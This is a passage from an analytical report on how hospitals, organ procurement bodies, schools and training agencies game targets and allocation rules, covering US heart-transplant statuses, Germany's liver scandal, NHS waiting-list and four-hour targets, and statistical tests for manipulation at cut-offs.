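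Boards later denied the requests of 115 of these patients. Of the 67 who had received a heart in Status 2, 32 would otherwise have been in Status 4 and 19 in Status 6. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 7,381 other candidates were passed over for these 115 hearts, and that 117 of those candidates died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Each heart can save only one person, so the denied exceptions deprived at most 115 other patients of those particular hearts, and most of the 117 would not have received one of them anyway. It may be more troubling that 1,972 patients received hearts before the board had seen their requests, which it went on to approve, because a board has little reason to refuse a request when the patient already has the heart.

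Reviewing requests after patients receive the higher status makes sense if patients would die waiting for an advance review. Ahn and colleagues doubt this, because only 91 of the 8,269 patients died or deteriorated too far for a transplant before their requests reached the board. But that figure overstates the safety of advance review, because all 8,269 already had the higher status while they waited, and a quarter of them got a heart within days. The national board that has reviewed liver exceptions in advance since 2019 is a better precedent. After it began work, approval rates fell, decisions came faster, and deaths on the waiting list did not rise.

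In August 2025, members of the OPTN's heart committee raised concerns about the "perceived misuse" of exceptions and the lack of any consequences for it (OPTN, 2025). They also noted that very long waits lead hospitals to request exceptions for patients who may not meet the formal criteria. In September the committee chose exception reform as one of its next projects, which could include a national board for adults and advance review of exception requests.

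An advantage of exceptions is that a hospital can explain in writing how much danger a patient is in, without having to put a pump in him to prove it. If the OPTN made exceptions much harder to get but left the device criteria alone, some doctors might use pumps instead.

### Sicker patients, better devices and fewer deaths

Defenders of the 2018 rule can point to better outcomes for patients on the waiting list. White, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, compared patients in the old top tier with patients in the new Statuses 1 to 3, excluding anyone on ECMO. The share who died or deteriorated too far for a transplant within a year of joining the list fell from 19% to 7%. Three-year survival after transplant hardly changed, at 86% under the old rule and 85% under the new one. White and colleagues suggest that the rule directed hearts to sicker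 patients, that hospitals became more willing to list such patients, and that newer devices kept more of them alive.

The evidence that patients became sicker is mixed. Slightly more had diabetes and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. But the share on a ventilator when they joined the list fell from 7% to 2%, the share on heart drugs stayed at 44%, and the hearts of the two groups pumped about the same amount of blood. The largest change was in the share on balloon pumps, which rose from 15% to 33%. White and colleagues count the pump as a sign of greater illness, but that assumes doctors weren't using pumps to gain priority.

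Better devices probably explain some of the improvement. A pump that works well lowers its users' death rate, so balloon-pump patients could have died less often than others in Status 2 even if they would have been in serious danger without the pump. This is a weakness of using deaths on the waiting list to measure urgency. The pump's effectiveness does not explain why its use jumped so soon after October 2018, because balloon pumps were already an old technology.

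The death rate among the most urgent patients also fell, from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years, and their median wait fell from 112 to 39 days, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*. The rule was meant to speed up transplants for people in great danger, and some patients are surely alive because it did. But a group's death rate also falls when healthier people join it. For example, a top group might have 100 patients, of whom 30 would die waiting. If doctors move in another 50, of whom only 5 would die, the group's death rate drops from 30% to 23% without any benefit to the original 100.

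The death rate for the whole waiting list avoids this problem, because moving patients between statuses does not affect it. For adults it fell from 14.9 deaths per 100 patient-years in 2013 to 8.7 in 2019, the first full year of the new rule, and then barely changed, reaching 8.4 in 2024. Over the whole period, surgeons also transplanted many more hearts, partly because they began to accept donors with hepatitis C and donors whose hearts had stopped. The rule does not seem to have made waiting more dangerous overall, though there is little sign that the later growth in the use of pumps and exceptions made it safer.

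There is therefore strong evidence that the rule changed treatment, but weaker evidence on how many of the extra pumps were unnecessary. No register records a doctor's reasons, and a doctor may have had two. A patient who is getting worse may do somewhat better on a pump than on drugs, and the higher status that comes with a pump may be what decides the treatment.

### Tightening the criteria for Status 2

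In 2023 the OPTN heart committee considered moving patients with a balloon pump down to Status 3. It decided against this because the pump is the right treatment for some patients in great danger, who would also have lost priority. Instead, the proposal that went to the OPTN board that December requires hospitals to try heart drugs before inserting the pump, and to show that the drugs did not stabilise the patient (OPTN, 2023).

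In the proposal that Carmack and Messick describe, a hospital has two ways to qualify a patient:

- Within the seven days before the pump, the patient received either one heart drug at a high dose or at least two at lower doses. While on the drugs, and within a single 24-hour period, he still had low blood pressure, a weak output from the heart and high pressure in the vessels of the lungs.
- If the hospital could not take these measurements in time, the patient had at least one sign of an emergency in the 24 hours before the pump, such as needing CPR or having a systolic blood pressure below 70.

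Either route gives the patient 14 days in Status 2. To extend this, the hospital must show that he is still on the drugs and that an attempt to take him off the pump within the previous 48 hours failed. The committee applied the same test to pumps such as the Impella, so that hospitals could not avoid it by switching devices. It left out devices that require major surgery, reasoning that no doctor would implant one just to gain priority.

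The committee also checked how many earlier patients would have met the new rule. Between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 balloon-pump registrations at Status 2 between October 2018 and October 2021 had no record of the required drugs. This does not mean that most of those pumps were unnecessary, because hospitals had no reason to record a drug trial that the earlier rule did not require, and some of the patients might have qualified as emergencies. As a forecast, the range also assumes that hospitals will not change their behaviour, but those that know the new rule can try the drugs first.

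Requiring doctors to try drugs first makes it harder to use a pump to raise a patient's priority, because they have to delay the pump and document that the drugs failed. But the requirement applies only to patients who enter Status 2 by the standard route, and exceptions already accounted for more than half of Status 2 assignments. According to September minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee expected exception requests to rise at first as hospitals adapted.

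The board approved the change in December 2023, but a federal review of the new data forms delayed it until 17 September 2025. The OPTN planned to evaluate it after six, 12 and 18 months by counting the patients who qualified with each device and comparing their death rates. The 2024 figures on pumps and statuses predate the change.

The OPTN has already evaluated one reform in this way, an October 2022 change to what hospitals must show to extend a patient's time in a status. *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report* (Kian and Lindblad, 2025) covers the first two years. According to the September minutes, the OPTN's policy oversight committee appeared to agree that the change had achieved its aims. That judgement concerned extensions, so it is weak evidence about how hospitals will respond to a stricter test for entering Status 2.

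### Falsified data in Germany

In Germany, some transplant staff changed patients' records rather than their treatment. Since late 2006, Germany has ranked most patients waiting for a liver by their MELD score, which uses blood tests to predict the risk of death within three months. One of these tests measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which would make a patient with failed kidneys look healthier than he is. The formula therefore gives anyone on regular dialysis the maximum creatinine value of 4 milligrams per decilitre.

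That correction made a false report very valuable. Creatinine enters the standard MELD formula as 9.57 times its natural logarithm. A patient with a normal level of 1 gets nothing from this term, but if his hospital reports that he is on dialysis he gets

9.57 × ln(4) ≈ 13 points

on a scale that runs from 6 to 40. His doctors do not have to treat him any differently.

In 2012 it became public that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported dialysis that patients had not received. Inspectors then checked liver programmes across Germany and found systematic breaches of the rules at four hospitals, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster. The surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case was tried for attempted manslaughter and acquitted in 2015, and the country's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal in 2017. Falsifying waiting-list data was not a specific offence until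 parliament made it one in 2013.

Both the German false reports and the American pumps moved some patients ahead of others who may have needed an organ more. Inspectors could expose the German cases by comparing the reports with hospital files. In an American case, the patient would really have the reported pump, so an inspector would have to dispute the doctor's judgment that the patient needed it. American patients also bear the risks of the device, while German patients whose dialysis was invented faced no extra procedure.

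The German scandal harmed patients waiting for kidneys, hearts and lungs as well as livers, because fewer Germans became organ donors after it and one donor can provide several organs. The country had 1,200 deceased donors in 2011, 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27% in two years. The number reached a low of 797 in 2017.

The scandal probably explains only part of the fall in donor numbers, which had already dropped from 1,296 in 2010 to 1,200 in 2011, before the news broke. Hospital records also show that deaths that could have led to a donation increased between 2010 and 2015, while hospitals reported fewer of them to the foundation that coordinates donation. Overworked intensive care units may have contributed as much to the fall as public distrust. Still, the steepest drop came just after the revelations, and a scandal can do more damage to a system that relies on donations than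 to one funded by taxes.

### Organs that skip the list

Organ procurement organisations (OPOs) can also change who receives an organ. Each OPO recovers organs from people who have died in its part of the United States and offers them to patients in the order of a ranked list. Because an organ deteriorates while hospitals consider and refuse it, an OPO may bypass the list and offer the organ directly to a hospital that is likely to accept it quickly. This is called allocation out of sequence, and it used to happen with about 1% of organs.

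From 2021, federal regulators monitored each organ procurement organization (OPO) more closely for wasted organs. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this pressure led OPOs to skip patients on the waiting list much more often. The share of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, and the share for all organs reached about 20% in 2024. OPOs allocated hearts out of sequence less often, but that share was also rising.

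An OPO that skips the list to save a kidney that would otherwise be discarded does what the regulators wanted. But if a patient near the top would have accepted the kidney, the OPO has only saved itself work, and a patient with a stronger claim has lost the kidney. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that most of the growth in out-of-sequence allocation was necessary, because the number of discarded organs rose over the same period. That suggests they are right but doesn't prove it, since OPOs under pressure to recover more organs may have taken more that were hard to place, which would increase both discards and the need for quick offers. Out-of-sequence organs also went disproportionately to better-off patients, which is harder to justify by the need for speed.

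Federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, and the out-of-sequence share fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Such a quick fall suggests that OPOs could have followed the list more often before. The fall would be less welcome if it caused more organs to go to waste. OPOs are also still under pressure to perform. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a judge in Florida has cleared a new federal rule meant to remove poorly performing OPOs.

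In July 2025 the OPTN paused its work on replacing the six heart statuses with a continuous score so that it could first deal with out-of-sequence allocation, a problem that mostly concerned kidneys. Members of the heart committee objected that the existing heart system was flawed and that heart patients were at greater risk of dying than patients waiting for other organs. They did not yet know how often hearts were allocated out of sequence, and in September they asked for the data.

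## Services that meet the target by timing, selection and reclassification

American organ procurement organisations skipped more patients on the waiting list after regulators began to monitor how many organs they wasted. Hospitals, schools and training agencies face similar pressure when a government sets them targets and rewards or punishes their managers according to the results. How managers respond can decide which patients, pupils or jobseekers get help, and how soon.

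Soviet factories worked to targets for about 60 years, and economists documented how their managers coped. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, draw on that history to analyse English health services in the early 2000s. They describe three effects:

- A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's performance. A manager who does very well gets a harder target, so he holds back. In the economist Alec Nove's words, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".
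- A threshold effect occurs when everyone has to reach the same standard. Units below it try harder, but those above it can let their performance slip, so results crowd around the target.
- Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of something that matters but that nobody measures. Soviet factories neglected quality in this way.

Planners who try to reduce one of the first two effects tend to make the other worse. If they base each hospital's target on its own record, a good hospital has a reason to hide how much better it could do. If they set one national target, the same hospital has no reason to exceed it.

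### Ambulances and appointments in England

From 2001 the English health department published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust, a public body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined about 50 measures, including a few key targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of trusts that did badly faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs.

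From 1996, ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 this became a key target for the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The altered records had a spike in responses at eight minutes, instead of the uneven decline with each extra minute seen in unaltered records. Trusts also differed in when they started timing and in which calls they classed as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

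Other trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. Unlike correcting a recorded time, this gets ambulances to more people within eight minutes. It could save more lives overall, but people in the countryside would wait longer, and the trust's average would not show it.

Hospitals had targets for how long patients waited for a first appointment or an operation. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following incorrect procedures, but others appeared to be deliberate. Another auditor then made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

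The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe came from a large hospital's eye department, which met its target for new patients without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Family doctors' practices had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many practices therefore refused to book appointments any further ahead. A practice that did this met its target, but patients who wanted to see their doctor the following week were worse off.

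The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming at 7% to 33% of the organisations examined. These figures are a rough guide at best, because each study looked for particular kinds of gaming and nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look too closely at figures that showed its policy succeeding.

### The four-hour emergency target

The best evidence on whether such a target helps patients comes from emergency departments. From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95% in November 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average of $140 it received for treating a patient.

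As hospitals prepared for the target, the reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but in a survey only 77% said they had. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours.

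*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Departures rose steeply just before the four-hour mark and dropped immediately afterwards. Most of the recorded times seem to have been genuine. Certain final digits are often overrepresented in invented times, and by this test hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

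Gruber and colleagues estimated how long patients would have waited without the target, using much the same method as Dee and colleagues did for New York's exam scores. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to fill in the period between. They chose the later limit so that the surplus of departures before four hours equalled the shortage after it. They could not compare waits before and after the target because nobody had collected suitable data before 2004, and the target covered the whole country, so there was no untreated group.

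By this method, the target shortened the average stay by 21 minutes for patients in that period and seven minutes for all patients. Patients who would otherwise have stayed more than four hours left 59 minutes sooner on average.

Estimating the effect on deaths was harder. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate among those who leave in the fourth hour, even if the target harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this change in the mix of patients would produce by itself. For example, suppose that 60% of the patients leaving in the fourth hour would have left by then anyway and would have had a death rate of 2%. The other 40% left in time only because of the target, and would have had a death rate of 4% without it. The expected rate is then

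0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8%

If only 2.4% of these patients died, the target prevented 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, or 14% of those expected. The figures in this example are invented, but Gruber and colleagues found an effect of this size on deaths within 30 days.

| Outcome for patients leaving in the fourth hour | Estimated effect of the target | Relative to the expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the hospital | +4.6 percentage points | +12.2% |
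| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +4.6% |
| Cost of hospital stays over 30 days | +$126 per patient | +5% |
| Died within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 21 minutes and 14%. The reduction in deaths within a year of the visit was about 3%, mainly because many more patients die over a year than over a month. The number of deaths prevented was only slightly smaller, so most of the people the target saved seem to have lived at least another year.

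Doctors also gamed the target by admitting more patients. Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of procedures or the length of hospital stays. Many of the extra admissions, which the government paid for, were apparently made only to stop the clock on patients' waiting time.

Those admissions could also have saved lives, since a patient on a ward has nurses nearby. To separate the two explanations, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Patients with more severe conditions had larger reductions in waiting and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were busy, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on quiet days, but its effects on waiting and deaths hardly changed. Both comparisons suggest that faster care, rather than the extra admissions, reduced deaths.

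The main weakness is an assumption about which patients staff hurried through. If staff chose the easiest patients, those left behind would be unusually sick, and the target would appear to save lives even if staff had only selected whom to hurry. Gruber and colleagues checked for this using patient characteristics that the target could not change. The hurried patients were about the expected age and had come by ambulance about as often as expected, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small, if anything. An emergency department also rarely had more than three or four patients approaching the limit at once, so staff had little opportunity to choose among them.

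Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasted only a year. British officials then valued a year of life at between $28,000 and $42,000, so the target was close to good value even on that cautious assumption. The estimate covers only the effect of the four-hour limit on hospitals as they were in 2011–13. It leaves out the costs and benefits of the staff and computer systems that hospitals had already added to meet the target.

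### Choosing whom to help

Some services can choose whom they help, unlike a hospital emergency department, which has to treat whoever arrives. Staff at Campbell's employment office, for instance, concentrated on the people who were easiest to place in jobs, a practice economists call cream-skimming.

The people who are easiest to place in work may gain the least from help. Training might raise one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 40%. The second jobseeker gains four times as much, but an agency judged by how many of its trainees find work would prefer the first.

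The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor and unemployed people in the United States. States gave the agencies providing it bonuses based largely on how many trainees had jobs, and at what wages, around the time they left the programme. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared these results with what trainees had gained from the programme, using an experiment that had offered training to some applicants at random. The short-term results were only weakly related to the long-term gains, and sometimes a better result accompanied a smaller gain.

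The bonuses were therefore a poor guide to which agencies did the most good. But for the same reason, Heckman and colleagues found that cream-skimming made little difference to the programme's total benefit. The applicants most likely to find work did not gain consistently more or less from training than the others. Cream-skimming was still unfair to the people agencies turned away. Staff also did not always follow the incentive. An earlier study by Heckman, Smith and Taber found that staff at a training centre in Texas tended to favour applicants with worse prospects.

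Agencies could also choose when to report a result. They recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day they formally closed her file, which could be up to about three months after her training ended. An agency could close the file at once if she had found work and otherwise wait. At the end of the accounting year, an agency that had already earned its bonus, or had no chance of it, could close the files of jobless trainees without losing anything, so that they would not count against it the next year.

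*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that training agencies timed their reports to meet their targets, and that this made the training less effective. This suggests that the agencies were using time and money on the reports that they could have used to help trainees.

Schools usually can't select their pupils, but teachers can decide which ones to spend time on. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, the United States judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, a school gets full credit when a teacher raises a pupil from 48 to 50, but none when she raises another from 10 to 40.

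In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils who took the state test after it began to count under the Act with pupils who had taken it a year earlier and had similar scores when younger. Reading and maths scores rose in the middle of the range but not among the weakest pupils. The same thing had happened after Chicago introduced its own system in 1996. The difficulty of passing varied between grades and years, and the pupils who gained most tended to be those near the pass mark at the time. This supports the idea that teachers were shifting their attention to these pupils, since the gains from a general improvement in teaching would not have shifted with the pass mark.

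Unlike the New York teachers who re-scored exams, the Chicago teachers had to get their pupils to earn higher marks, and some pupils probably learned more as a result. But the weakest pupils, whom the Act was meant to help, were harmed.

### Moving people out of the count

Most targets include exceptions or depend on definitions, and a service can exploit these without treating anyone differently. English hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for any emergency patient they were admitting, so that nobody would spend the night on a trolley. Some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Hood and Piotrowska call this "creative categorization" and say it happens because somebody has to decide what counts as a bed, and ordinary words are loose enough for them to choose a convenient answer. They also warn that officials who create new categories to prevent gaming create new boundaries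 to exploit.

Leaving disabled pupils' scores out of a school's average is fair to schools that teach many children with severe learning difficulties. But it also lets a school raise its average by classifying more low-scoring pupils as disabled.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), Figlio and Getzler followed pupils in several Florida counties before and after the state introduced a new test for judging schools. Schools became more likely to classify poor pupils and those with low previous scores as disabled, and tended to put them in categories exempt from the test. High-poverty schools did this most. The test may have alerted some teachers to disabilities they had missed, but that would not explain why the increase was concentrated in the exempt categories.

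Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, tested motive more sharply. In the 1990s, a Texas school's rating depended on the pass rates of several groups, including Black, Hispanic, white and poor pupils, and one weak group could hold back the whole school. Exempting a pupil from the test helped most if the pupil belonged to that group. Cullen and Reback found that exemptions rose more where they would help the rating, although the effect was moderate. They see a conflict between making allowances for a school's intake and making its rating hard to manipulate.

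A pupil whose school moves him into special education may get smaller classes and more help, but he may also face lower expectations for the rest of his schooling. Neither study shows which outcome was more common.

### Paying hospitals to remove patients from waiting lists

English hospitals are now in a dispute about who belongs on their waiting lists. The government wants them to start treating 92% of patients within 18 weeks of referral, a standard they last met in 2016. In early 2026 the waiting list stood at 7.3 million cases, which is more than the number of patients because one person can be waiting for several treatments. Hospitals check the list for duplicates, people who have had private treatment and people who no longer need care, a process the NHS calls validation. A list that includes such cases does overstate need.

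In 2025–26 NHS England paid hospitals to remove more cases from their waiting lists. In a parliamentary answer, *Surgery*, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) said that hospitals received £33 for each extra "clock stop", which ends a case's recorded wait, above an agreed baseline. A hospital could therefore earn as much by wrongly removing a patient as by deleting a duplicate entry, unless someone noticed.

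*Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a dossier that the MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator, puts the payments at £32.5 million over the year. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops. The health department says it holds no central count of the cases removed through validation, but it estimated that hospitals removed about 250,000 more cases during a "validation sprint" from April to June 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. HSJ's *NHSE pays three trusts £1m each to remove patients from waiting lists* reports that three trusts received more than £1 million each, enough for over 30,000 clock stops per trust at the same rate.

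Critics became suspicious because the list was shrinking although hospitals were completing fewer cases than they took on. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, calculated that hospitals completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. The difference consists of "unreported removals", which analysts work out from the other figures:

unreported removals = list at start + new referrals − completed cases − list at end

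Healthcare Management's *Think tank* cites research by the Health Foundation, a charity, that shows how much these removals can matter. For every 100 cases on their lists, hospital trusts outside a special improvement programme added 276.6, completed 236.2 and removed 41.7 for other reasons. The lists therefore shrank by 1.3, but would have grown by 40.4 without the other removals.

The Times reported that hospitals had cut the waiting list by 86,000 in November 2025 only by removing patients through validation. The health department replied, "This is not true," according to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*. Officials have said repeatedly that more than 85% of removals are completed cases. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) reports that unreported removals made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14% since 2021.

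NHS England also explains that patients whose removals are "unreported" may still have been treated. If a hospital discovers in May that it treated a patient in March, it takes her off the list but does not count her among May's completed cases. By linking records, NHS England found that at least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87% of reported ones. Hospitals recorded a reason for only 113,000 cases, a few per cent of the year's total, and 49% of those patients had started treatment. These cases may not be typical.

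One of the strongest accusations came in June 2026, when an MP told the Commons that hospitals had "wiped" 350,000 people off the list "with no treatment", according to Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists*. If that figure refers to unreported removals, many of those patients had probably received care.

The 85% figure does not show what made the list shrink. The change in the list is a small difference between the large numbers of patients joining and leaving it, so even a modest rise in removals can account for much of the change. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* counted 4.6 million unreported removals in the government's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. It attributed 17% of the shift from a growing list to a shrinking one to this increase. But it also calculated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of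 330,000 if removals had stayed the same. On that calculation, the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall itself.

Nobody outside the NHS can tell how many of the extra removals were mistakes or gaming. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) told Andrew that the figures do not yet clearly distinguish patients who were treated from those removed without treatment. The figures also don't show how many patients later went back on the list, which would be the most useful evidence of whether hospitals had removed the wrong people. NHS guidance requires a doctor to agree before a hospital sends a patient back to her GP, and the hospital must write to both the patient and the GP, but the government has published no figures on how often hospitals follow this guidance.

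Hospitals had until March 2026 to raise the share of patients waiting under 18 weeks to 65%. Shortly before the deadline, Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* described a "last minute scramble" and another rise in unreported removals. By September, RCS England (2026), the surgeons' professional body, reported that the number of cases waiting more than a year had risen by over 17% since March. Hospitals may have put off these patients to meet the deadline or eased their efforts afterwards, but rising demand could also explain the increase.

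### When a gamed target still does good

Services without targets may do worse than services that game them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt England's star ratings. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had been waiting more than a year for hospital admission, compared with almost none in England. Auditors found deliberate misreporting at only three of 41 English trusts, so false records can hardly explain a gap that large. But the comparison leaves out care that had no target, such as the follow-up appointments at the eye department.

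The four-hour target probably did good because time matters in an emergency. Even a doctor who wanted only to avoid a fine had to move the patient along, and the faster care helped the patient. A school that reclassifies a weak pupil to improve its rating does nothing to help him read. A target is therefore more likely to remain useful despite gaming if the easiest way to meet it also does some good.

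The harm can fall on people who are not in the data. Gruber and colleagues measured waits from the moment a patient entered the department. If a hospital kept ambulances queuing outside, someone having a heart attack at home might have waited longer for an ambulance, and if she died, the study would not have counted her death against the target. Inspectors had documented such queues by 2003, but it is unclear how common they were in 2011–13. The estimate of lives saved is convincing for patients who reached the department, but less complete as an assessment of the policy.

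A target also cannot make up for a shortage of beds. In January 2026, more than 71,000 emergency patients in England waited over 12 hours for a bed after a doctor decided to admit them, the most in any month since records began in 2010.

Bevan and Hood worry more deeply that gaming spreads. Managers who honestly report a missed target may lose their jobs while less scrupulous ones keep theirs, so over time more managers learn to game. They compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The four-hour target was still saving lives at least six years after it came into force, which is some reason to doubt that this always happens.

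## How gaming is anticipated and detected

Officials often learn about gaming only after it has gone on for years. Colombia replaced its poverty score about five years after municipalities began manipulating scores to put families below the cut-off. Designers can foresee some gaming before a rule takes effect, and analysts can find much of the rest in the records.

### Questions to ask before launch

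For each proxy, a designer can ask who could change its value, how much money or effort that would take, who records it and who would notice the change. Suppose a council plans to give £300 heating grants to households at risk from the cold and is considering three proxies.

| Proxy | Who can move it | Cost of moving it | Who records it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area of the home | The owner | Building work worth far more than the grant | The tax office | Valuers and neighbours |
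| Income stated on the form | The applicant | A false figure and some risk of a penalty | The applicant | The tax office, if the council can compare records |
| Doctor's letter about lung disease | The patient or the doctor | A few minutes | The doctor | Probably nobody |

The doctor's letter may be the easiest of the three to game, even though it looks like expert evidence. The doctor wants to help the patient, and nobody at the council can contradict her. Floor area is almost impossible to fake, but it may be a poor guide to who is cold.

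The council should ask these questions again if it raises the grant or if another agency starts using the same score, since either change gives people more to gain.

People who work with a proxy every day are well placed to answer these questions. Before the 2018 heart rule, commenters correctly warned that hospitals would use more balloon pumps. But Jacob and Levitt, who studied cheating by Chicago teachers in *Rotten Apples*, doubt that anyone can foresee every way people will game a scheme. Designers should therefore also record how scores are distributed before a rule takes effect. Researchers who studied England's four-hour target had no such record.

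### Why simulations on old data mislead

Before launching a rule, officials often apply it to an existing survey to see who would qualify. Suppose a council plans a grant for households with incomes below £15,000. In its survey, 1,200 households are below the limit and another 500 have incomes up to £2,000 above it. The council therefore predicts that it will pay 1,200 grants, at a cost of £360,000. If 40% of those 500 households understate their income once a grant depends on it, the council will pay 200 more grants and overspend by £60,000, and one recipient in seven will have an income above the limit.

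Statisticians often test a formula by fitting it to one part of a survey and checking its predictions on the rest. This can show that the formula has picked up quirks of the sample, but it can't expose gaming, because every household in both parts answered when nothing depended on the answers. The test may even favor an indicator that families can easily manipulate. If owning a television predicts income well in the survey, it will get a large weight in the formula, and families will then have a strong reason to hide their televisions.

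Old records of what professionals did, such as those behind the American heart committee's forecast for its stricter balloon-pump rule, have the same weakness.

A more useful simulation assumes several levels of response. The council could calculate its costs if none, a fifth, two-fifths or four-fifths of the households within reach of the limit understated their income. If a response of one-fifth would exhaust the budget, the council needs better checks or a different proxy. A pilot would show how people respond, but a short one may show less gaming than the full programme would. In Colombia, the gap at the cut-off kept widening for several years.

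### Testing for a jump at a cut-off

Once a rule is in use, the easiest test for gaming requires only a list of scores and the cut-off. Scores that nobody has manipulated usually spread smoothly, so about as many families should fall just below an arbitrary line as just above it. Suppose 400 families score within one point below a poverty cut-off and 300 within one point above. If each of the 700 were equally likely to fall on either side, we would expect 350 below, with a standard deviation of √700 / 2, or about 13. The actual 400 is nearly four standard deviations higher, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

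This quick count can raise a false alarm where the number of families changes steeply with the score. The economist Justin McCrary published a test in 2008 that allows for the slope. The analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off. She fits a line to the bin counts on each side, giving more weight to the nearest bins, and extends both lines to the cut-off. The test compares the heights at which they arrive:

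jump = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If the lines reach the cutoff at 400 families per point above and 600 below, the jump is ln(400/600), or about −0.41. The analyst divides this by its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance. If the standard error is 0.1, the jump is about four times what chance would typically produce.

The results of McCrary's test can depend on the width of the bins. Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma later developed a version without bins. It starts from the share of families with scores at or below each value. This share rises faster where there are more families, so its slope at any score gives the density there. The test fits a separate curve to the share on each side of the cut-off and compares the slopes at the cut-off.

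Both tests can miss gaming. If clerks push some families below the line and an equal number above it, the changes cancel out. If families can lower their scores but can't control by how much, their scores will be spread out below the cut-off, with no sharp jump. A small programme may have too few cases near the cut-off for the tests to detect anything. In a very large programme, the test may detect a jump too small to matter, so an analyst also needs to know how many cases have moved.

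### Counting the excess

To estimate that number, analysts compare the recorded distribution with a counterfactual, the distribution they would expect without the cut-off. In this invented example, households with a poverty score of 50 or less qualify for a benefit. Well away from the cut-off, the number of households rises by ten with each point, and the analyst assumes it would have done so near the cut-off too.

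| Score | Expected households | Recorded households | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 470 | 470 | 0 |
| 48 | 480 | 500 | +20 |
| 49 | 490 | 540 | +50 |
| 50 | 500 | 620 | +120 |
| 51 | 510 | 400 | −110 |
| 52 | 520 | 460 | −60 |
| 53 | 530 | 510 | −20 |
| 54 | 540 | 540 | 0 |

There are 20 + 50 + 120 = 190 more households than expected at or just below the cut-off, a surplus economists call the excess mass, and 190 fewer than expected just above it. The simplest explanation is that 190 households moved down, or 12% of the 1,560 that would naturally have scored 51 to 53. If more households were missing above the cut-off than had appeared below it, some might not have applied at all.

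The weak point is the number of households expected at each score, which nobody has observed. To estimate it, the analyst has to decide how far from the cut-off the gaming reaches. If she assumed that it affected only scores of 50 and 51, she would fit her curve to the distorted counts at 48, 49, 52 and 53, and would underestimate the excess.

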